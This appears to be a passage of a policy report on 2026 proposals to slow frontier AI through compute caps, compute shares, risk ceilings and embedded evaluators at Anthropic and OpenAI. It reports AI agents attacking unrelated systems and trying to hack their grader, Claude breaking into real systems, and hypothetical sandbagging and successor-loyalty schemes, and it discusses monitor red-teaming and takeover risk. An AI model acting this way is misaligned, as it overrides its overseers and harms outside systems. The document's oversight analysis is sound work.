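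| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^26 run is worth after two years | Cap that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 10^28 | 10^24 |

Part of the uncertainty arises because developers rarely publish their training compute, so analysts have to estimate it. If analysts have overestimated it for recent models in particular, efficiency has risen faster than they think.

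Under a cap, algorithmic progress could be slower or faster than in the past. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the historical gain came from methods that help large runs more than small ones. Some of that gain would disappear if developers could not make their runs larger. But developers now use models for part of the research into better methods, which could push the rate of progress well above any past rate.

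Even a weakening cap slows progress if developers would otherwise have exceeded it. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. If compute grew 4.2 times a year and efficiency improved sixfold each year, effective compute would grow about 25 times in one year and 635 times in two. With compute frozen, it would grow 36 times in two years. A government that wanted time to prepare would benefit from the slowdown, but it could not tell the public that models would stay at today's level of danger.

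### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

All of this assumes that the cap constrains developers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave reason to doubt that on 4 December 2026, when he responded to OpenAI's proposal for limits based on pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models took.

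Kaplan expects the pattern to last. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even with no restrictions on the pace of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need a great deal of it to run experiments and generate training data. A cap on individual training runs doesn't limit that work, so a company could use 10^27 operations to find a better method and then train a model with it while staying under the cap.

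Even before the disclosure, there was a sign that capability no longer tracked the size of training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it, as Transformer reported. But a developer can cut pretraining while using more compute for reinforcement learning, so the estimate does not show that total training compute fell. Anthropic's figure does not have this gap, because it includes reinforcement learning, as company co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong.

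backslashN considered this very bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute. One such plan would make advances in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners thought, smaller and less visible clusters become dangerous sooner.

Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov suspects that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, took more than 10^26 operations. If the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26, and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it today. These numbers are guesses, but the difference between most models and the strongest ones is important because whether a cap works depends on how much compute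 the most dangerous abilities require. Anthropic has not published that figure.

A cap's effect also depends on its level. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 would not have affected most of the year's Claude models, which used less than a tenth of it. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24, a hundredth of Anthropic's figure, so the disclosure does not show that anyone can build a frontier model below that threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, however, it makes up that hundredfold difference in a little over two and a half years. The research ban would have to prevent those gains.

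### What it means for laws with a 10^26 threshold

California's law SB 53 does not cap training. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If its revenue in the previous year was more than $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework.

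One large run is therefore enough to bring a company under the law, and Anthropic would remain covered even if nearly all its models were smaller. But some duties apply to particular models, such as publishing a report when releasing a new frontier model and telling the state about critical safety incidents involving one. Neither duty applies to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it is more capable than a larger model that is covered. A developer that never started a run above the threshold would have no duties under the law. 机器之心 notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

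McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

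A threshold of 10^25 would match the European Union's and cover many more models. It would also weaken over time in the same way, because at a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to assess the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to enact.

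### Using tests to lower the cap

However, a cap could be adjusted over time. Evaluators could test models regularly, work out how much compute now produces a given level of danger, and lower the cap to match. Inspectors would still check compute, but the cap would depend on the results of capability tests.

Suppose in January a model trained with 10^26 operations just reaches an agreed trigger, such as giving novices a certain amount of help with a dangerous biological procedure. In July the evaluators test models that the developer has trained with its newest methods, at 2 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 operations. The smallest does not reach the trigger, but the other two do. The cap then drops below 4 × 10^25.

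For this to work, evaluators need models of several sizes that use the developer's best current methods. Training the three in the example specially for this purpose would take 1.4 × 10^26 operations in total, more than the largest run the original cap allowed. Developers train smaller models for their own purposes, but they would have a reason to keep their best methods out of any model whose results might lower the cap. Evaluators would need access to training records and code to detect this.

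The regulator would also have to decide which company's efficiency to base the cap on. If Anthropic can reach the trigger with half the compute a competitor needs, a common cap based on Anthropic's methods restricts the competitor more than safety requires, while one based on the competitor's methods lets Anthropic pass the trigger. Separate caps would solve this, but they would penalise each company for its own discoveries and give it another reason to hide them.

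The cap also has to be lowered quickly, because at a sixfold yearly gain it is too high by a factor of about 1.6 after three months and about 2.4 after six. A regulator could allow for this by setting the cap below the measured danger point, much as Anthropic tried to do with its safety buffer in 2023. That would not work if every reduction needed a new statute or the consent of two rival governments. A lower cap also would not cover models that developers have already trained, so the regulator would need a separate limit on further training, like the one in the draft treaty.

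The most serious difficulty is that a cap lowered to keep pace with efficiency gains eventually becomes too low to enforce. A cap that started at 10^26 operations and fell sixfold a year would reach about 7.7 × 10^22 after four years. By the draft treaty's arithmetic, 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about eight weeks, and the treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. Regulators could use accurate tests to decide where to set the cap, but the tests would not help them find small clusters.

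## July and August 2026: Proposals to divide companies' compute and limit their risk

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 within a week, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signers included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. According to a tally in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

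### What the signers asked for

The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing, or deliberately moderating how fast companies develop more capable models.

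The developers wanted the means to slow down later. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The letter does not specify a measurement, a result that would trigger a limit, the limit itself or a condition for lifting it.

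This vagueness let people who disagree sign the same text. Dean Ball of OpenAI has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers wrote the draft treaty with the 10^24 cap, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks". He argued that the public could take it to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signers mean AI that displaces humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase is ambiguous but thought the extra signatures were worth it.

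The claim about competition has some theoretical support. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, models two companies developing a technology that could ruin both and that grows more dangerous as it advances (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*). Each company would like the other to stop first, and neither knows whether its rival would stop in return. In the model, two rational companies almost always stop if trust is high, but both race until disaster if it is low.

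Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. At middling levels of trust, faster news about a rival makes it cheaper to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, so a company that would otherwise have stopped first may keep going. Only when detection becomes fast enough does early stopping become stable again. The signers were therefore right to ask for monitoring tools, but weak ones could leave the companies no better off. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and signed the letter.)

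### The reply on Noahpinion

In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published a two-part reply in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter. In the first part Fist and Khan accept that automated AI research could be dangerous but object that "pacing" could mean almost anything. They want the government to decide first which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and to set thresholds for them. The government would encourage a company to move compute and staff to other work only after the company crossed a threshold.

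That other work could spread the benefits of existing AI, for instance by building scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It could also make further automation safer, for example by developing better ways to control models or using AI to repair widely used software. Fist and Khan argue that society might gain more from this work than from companies concentrating on their own research.

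IFP's full report gives examples of possible thresholds, though it does not propose adopting them:

- Models improve by more than a set amount over a given period.
- An AI system develops an efficient way to break a major encryption standard, such as RSA or AES.
- Someone could use an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with commercially available equipment below a set cost.
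- One or more incidents of misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, cause more than a set amount of harm.

Setting thresholds first has a political advantage, because people who doubt that automated research will speed up AI much can agree to a limit they never expect to apply. But the example thresholds differ in how much warning they give. The misalignment threshold takes effect only after the harm has happened, and by the time a system can break RSA, the company that owns it already has a dangerous tool.

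In the second part, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI, write guidelines containing such thresholds. They would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs and how companies could move their resources without going out of business. Crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of moving those resources, so officials would still have to decide what to do while the research continued. This makes the plan easy to support in advance, but of limited use if models begin to improve every week.

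Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they recommend only preparations, including better technology for checking how companies use their chips. They report that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on this technology, and they warn that without it, pacing could in practice mean a complete pause. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough within the United States, and would use the new technology mainly for agreements between countries.

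### A domestic plan from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was more specific. It had already published a plan for the United States and China to pause frontier research together. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared that plan to a fairy tale because it relies on world leaders setting politics aside. After the letter appeared, the group spent most of a week working out what the US government could do alone. Its *How to pace the US frontier* presents the results as tentative.

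The government would begin with the simplest rule and adopt better ones as it became able to enforce them. It could start with a temporary pause, then require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and safety research. As an alternative to minimum shares, it could bar companies from using any model less than about nine months old in AI research. Eventually it would cap the risk that each company may create.

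The government would impose the pause by requiring companies to use their compute only to run finished models for outside customers. Any compute that customers did not need would stand idle. The companies would keep earning money but could not train new frontier models.

A company could prepare for the pause by generating and storing large amounts of training data. Its engineers could also keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. The pause would also stop safety research that needs compute, and an exception would require someone to decide what counts as safety research. AI Futures Project therefore treats the pause as a stopgap.

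### How 100 units of compute would be divided

The longer-lasting rule would require a company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and any AI systems that help with the research.

Safety research also produces knowledge that improves models. AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 safety units advance capabilities as much as 5 units of ordinary capability research would. Under that assumption, the effective amount of capability research doubles from 5 units to 10, the same as if the government required 90 units for customers and left the other 10 unrestricted.

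The result depends heavily on the assumed figure for spillover. If the safety work were worth 10 units of capability research, the total would be 15. Publication could increase spillover, since each company could also learn from its rivals' safety work.

Even so, the proposal would drastically increase safety's share of the compute that does not serve customers, to 83 per cent (25 of 30 units), compared with about 6 per cent at Anthropic in July.

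However, under a fixed share, the amount of compute a company can spend on capability research still grows with its total compute. Suppose a company would otherwise spend 60 of its 100 units on this research, and the rule cuts the effective amount to 10. If its total compute triples every year, it will be back at 60 units in about 20 months without breaking the rule. An unrestricted company would have 360 by then. The rule therefore delays the growth of the company's research compute by about 20 months but does not cap it.

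ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute may lose less capability than the size of the cut suggests.

### Publication in place of a definition of safety research

Regulators would struggle to catch a company that relabelled other work as safety research, because the company knows far more than they do about what it is doing, and much of the work serves both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

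AI Futures Project would avoid the question by requiring the company to publish whatever it does with the safety compute. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute finding a training method that is worth 3 units to anyone who uses it. If it keeps the method secret, it gains 2 units overall and its rivals gain nothing. If it has to publish, it still gains 2 units, but each rival gains 3 because it spent no compute finding the method. That leaves the company 1 unit worse off relative to each rival, so it would do better to use its safety compute for safety.

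This removes the competitive reason to cheat, but in the example every company still ends up with a better training method. A company that cared more about building powerful AI soon than about beating its rivals might cheat anyway. Partly for this reason, AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the share to perhaps 25 per cent once the research seemed to be improving safety without advancing capabilities too much.

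Safety experiments are most informative when researchers run them on a company's best models with its real code, but a company that had to publish all of that code would probably use older or simpler systems instead. The proposal therefore lets companies withhold some code, such as code that would reveal how a model is built, if they get approval first. Researchers could ask independent evaluators for further exceptions. The evaluators would see the full records and make sure that the company published any advance in capabilities.

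A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. AI Futures Project suggests that, instead of requiring publication, evaluators could confirm the work concerns safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using its findings to improve models. The required share would then depend on that estimate. This protects trade secrets better, but requires the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

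### How companies could get round the shares

Serving customers can also help a company develop its next model. The company could sell model access to an outside firm, have the firm generate training data with the model, and buy that data. The compute used to generate the data would count as external even though it served the company's research. The company could also train new models on records of its customers' conversations.

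AI Futures Project would close these gaps by barring companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data or other records of external use. Embedded evaluators would check that the customers were real and that the company obeyed both bans. If the penalties were severe enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient.

A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's post objected that METR's access at Anthropic, the only existing example of employee-level access, was voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm, then withdraw when an audit threatened its next training run. The objection is strong, because the shares of compute are easy to check only if the company cannot turn the auditor away.

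### Using capability tests to adjust the shares

AI Futures Project links tests to limits by having the government measure how fast models improve and then change the shares. The government, or independent evaluators acting for it, would test internal models as well as released ones. They could use a general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some secret benchmarks and more weight on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research.

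If capabilities rose too quickly, the government would raise the minimums. AI Futures Project does not say how fast is too fast or how much the minimums should rise. Raising them would also have a limited effect. If the customers' share rose from 70 to 75 units, no compute would remain for direct capability research, but the safety work would still advance capabilities as much as 5 units of that research. Effective capability research would therefore fall only by half, from 10 units to 5. To reduce it further, the government would have to cut the safety share or stop companies from using what they learned from the safety work.

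Companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, since a lower score would mean more compute for research. Evaluators could train a model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared. They could also use AI systems to search the company's research records for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. AI Futures Project thinks these methods would probably catch such deception.

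### What the model predicts

The group estimated the effect of the shares with its own forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will reach particular milestones. One is Automated Coder, the point at which AI fully automates coding and a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The simulation imposes the 70 and 25 per cent minimums when companies reach that point and uses the median assumptions of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland about how fast AI would otherwise progress.

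In the simulation, the shares lengthen the period between Automated Coder and much more capable AI, but most of the extra time comes at the lower levels of capability in that period. This is probably because a better model can do more research with the same 10 units of compute. AI Futures Project would prefer the delay to come later, when a mistake would be more dangerous and safety research could use more capable models.

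In the simulation, if the government imposes the shares earlier, AI takes longer to reach Automated Coder but then progresses faster than if the government had waited. Whether this is an improvement depends on which stage is more dangerous. The group's members put the median date for Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that Kokotajlo's estimate had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

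These results depend on how much AI research relies on compute rather than on ideas, which nobody knows well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which the length of task that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute. In this model, if compute grows as OpenAI has projected, AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take a person a month seven years later than extending the recent trend suggests. But the model excludes the possibility of AI continuing to improve itself through better software alone, which is the main danger the AI Futures Project wants to slow. It also concerns slower growth in compute, whereas the shares would reduce research compute once and then let it grow as before. The paper supports the idea that less compute means slower progress, but not any particular figure for the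 70 and 25 per cent rule.

### A ceiling on risk

Compute shares and capability scores are indirect ways to control danger. AI Futures Project proposes that evaluators eventually estimate the danger directly. It thinks this would probably be the best form of regulation if the government could run it competently.

The government would appoint several independent evaluators and give each employee-level access to every frontier company. For a set future period, such as the next month, each evaluator would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid any company from exceeding the ceiling. The estimates have to cover future risk because nobody could correct the rule after a catastrophe of this kind.

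A company would try to show that its work keeps risk below the ceiling by making a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The company might need a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to get unmonitored access to the company's computers. It would also have to convince the evaluators that its managers would follow the plan even when doing so was expensive.

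AI Futures Project illustrates the ceiling with numbers that it stresses are only an example. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from Automated Coder to beating top human experts at almost every intellectual task, with a 75 per cent chance that AI takes over irreversibly. The ceiling might lower that chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group says this works out at an average of roughly 1 per cent a month with three frontier companies.

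If each of the three companies creates a 1 per cent risk every month, the chance that all of them get through a month safely is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent. The chance that they get through 17 months is 0.99 multiplied by itself 51 times, which is about 60 per cent. This leaves a combined risk of 40 per cent after 17 months, assuming that the risks at different companies are independent. The table repeats the calculation for other ceilings and periods:

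| Monthly risk at each of three companies | Combined risk after 12 months | After 18 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 24% | 36% |
| 1% | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

The 2.5 per cent row roughly matches the full-speed case, in which the risk is 75 per cent after a year and a half. A ceiling of 1 per cent would therefore cut the monthly risk by more than half.

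But in this example the 40 per cent is used up in 17 months, slightly less than the 18 months the transition would take at full speed, and the ceiling is meant to make the transition slower. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about a year by acting alone. That would lengthen the transition to 30 months, and at 1 per cent a month the combined risk would reach 60 per cent. Keeping it to 40 per cent would require an average below 0.6 per cent a month. A slower transition reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the time increases.

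AI Futures Project itself calls the 1 per cent figure enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, a 1 per cent risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour. The harm could also be the permanent loss of human control or even extinction. The group chose the figure because it thinks the alternative is worse and because foreign competitors limit how far the United States can slow down alone. It warns that companies might find it extremely hard to get the risk down even to 1 per cent.

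### How much the ceiling depends on judgement

Nobody has a record of AI takeovers from which to estimate their frequency, whereas an aviation regulator can learn from millions of flights. If three evaluators put a company's risk for the next month at 0.2, 0.5 and 3 per cent, the equally weighted average is 1.2 per cent and the company exceeds the ceiling. If the most pessimistic evaluator counts for a fifth and the others for two-fifths each, the average is 0.9 per cent and the company may proceed. The same evidence can therefore lead to either result, depending on how much the government trusts each evaluator.

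The evaluators would also have to agree on what they were estimating. They could define a takeover as irreversible once a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, or only after a billion people have died. AI Futures Project prefers the earlier kind of definition because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the later stage, but it admits that this definition is vague and harder to agree on. Ideally, the group would set several risk ceilings, for outcomes ranging from lesser catastrophes to extinction. METR's existing risk report on frontier companies gives no numerical estimates, so evaluators would have to start making them.

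Companies would pressure the evaluators to produce low estimates. They might also train their models to look safer than they are, and AI Futures Project wants them to tell evaluators whether they have done this. Even honest estimates could give companies the wrong incentives, because a company can lower its risk for next month by adding monitoring but gets no credit for research that might make much more capable systems safe in five years. An estimate for one company may also leave out the risk that a rival steals its model.

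### Checking compute or judging risk

In its comparison, the AI Futures Project favours the risk ceiling if the government can run it well. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people. Under the compute shares, the company could keep using that model in its research as long as the company stayed within its 5 units. Under the ceiling, the evaluators' estimate of the risk would rise, and the company would have to withdraw the model or deal with the problem.

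The ceiling would also give companies a reason to choose safer methods. If one way of building models needed ten times as much compute but let people see how the models reasoned, a company might choose it to stay below the ceiling. Under fixed shares, the company would have little reason to do so, because the safer method would use up its small research allowance ten times as fast. The ceiling would allow faster progress when a company had strong evidence that its work was safe.

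Compute shares are easier to enforce than risk limits because evaluators can measure whether a company spent 70 per cent of its compute on customers. An official who took a bribe to ignore a violation would risk leaving a clear trace, whereas a biased estimate of existential risk would be much harder to prove. A government could also use risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, while the same compute shares would apply to every company.

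Recent events gave reason for that worry. Fortune reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi was most interested in the rule based on safety cases, despite its difficulty, and thought that a minimum share for safety could accompany it, though he noted the problem of defining safety work. The two rules would fit together reasonably well, since the minimum share would still restrict a company if its risk estimates were too low. A government could start counting compute to enforce the minimum share soon after it got access to the companies, but it would need evaluators with some record of sound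 judgement before it could rely on their estimates of risk.

The AI Futures Project's members disagreed about whether to start slowing development aggressively at once or wait until Automated Coder was near. They all supported an immediate, smaller trial, and recommended a published safety share of 5 to 20 per cent as the most useful rule to try first.

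## September to December 2026: Independent evaluators inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project's compute shares and risk ceiling both depend on evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps towards slower development. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, on 12 September 2026, and asked governments to require it of other companies.

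Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face. The agents had also tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved the same way could hijack computers across the whole internet.

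Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. The evaluators' judgement is important, but they have no power to stop a training run. Whether a government could safely base a limit on their findings depends on how much they can see and how often their methods would miss a danger.

### What an evaluator can learn inside a company

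Testing a model before release reveals little about how the company trained it or whether the company follows its own safety rules. Embedded evaluators could check such things "at the level of nuts and bolts", Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can also watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to employees.

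This access matters most when a limit concerns what a company does with its model. If a rule forbids a company to use a certain model to design or train its successor, no test of the model can show whether the engineers obey. An evaluator would have to read the records of who used the model and for what, then ask the engineers about anything that looked odd.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can expose problems before the evaluator has read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering records to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which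 contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes a different kind of gap at OpenAI. Over three weeks, two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators with access only to the finished model would probably never have learned that this monitoring was missing.

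### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team of six from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees can talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

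The exclusion of architecture is the most troubling, because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears in text that a monitor can read. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The METR team does not share its work with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

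METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

Evaluators had to negotiate for such terms. Amodei wrote in September that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The power to redact still matters, as METR found when Anthropic removed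 much of the evidence from its study of AI-driven acceleration.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, although Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It therefore needs Anthropic's consent to publish a warning about one of the capabilities most likely to justify a limit.

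The evaluators also differ in who pays them. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

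### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's essay by promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. On 16 November the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Their terms vary more than the shared label suggests:

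| Evaluator | What it examines | Duration | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Ongoing | Redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Redactions; statements by employees need confirmation |
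| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One assessment, with a second under discussion | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal workings | Unspecified | Unspecified; findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

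Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will send a team of six to examine four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not reward models for subverting their developers, demanding tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims come closer to a usable trigger than METR's much broader assignment at Anthropic, because evidence could disprove any of them. A rule could, for example, suspend a model's use in research if Apollo found that it had tried to subvert its developers.

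METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the one training run. It will see versions of the model saved during training, records of what the model did and monitoring alerts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a second assessment by METR, of OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on its scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of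 the OpenAI Foundation's board. A company might well use an internal-only model to build a successor, so a regulator that could read only the public report would miss the results it most needed.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will instead help OpenAI's researchers find and repair faults during training. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a government should not rely on it to decide whether OpenAI may continue a training run.

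### How far the access falls short

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In Amodei's essay, checking this was the first task of an embedded evaluator.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Even so, these rules give an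 employee who doubts a test result reason to hesitate before mentioning it.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, and says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated has the final say over much of it. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.

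OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it does not support the claim of employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

A narrow assessment can still be good enough for a narrow rule. If a limit depended only on whether one training run had rewarded deception, six people with the records of that run might answer the question better than a larger team with a vague assignment. But OpenAI had to agree to the questions, and a company that can exclude a question can prevent an answer that would trigger a limit.

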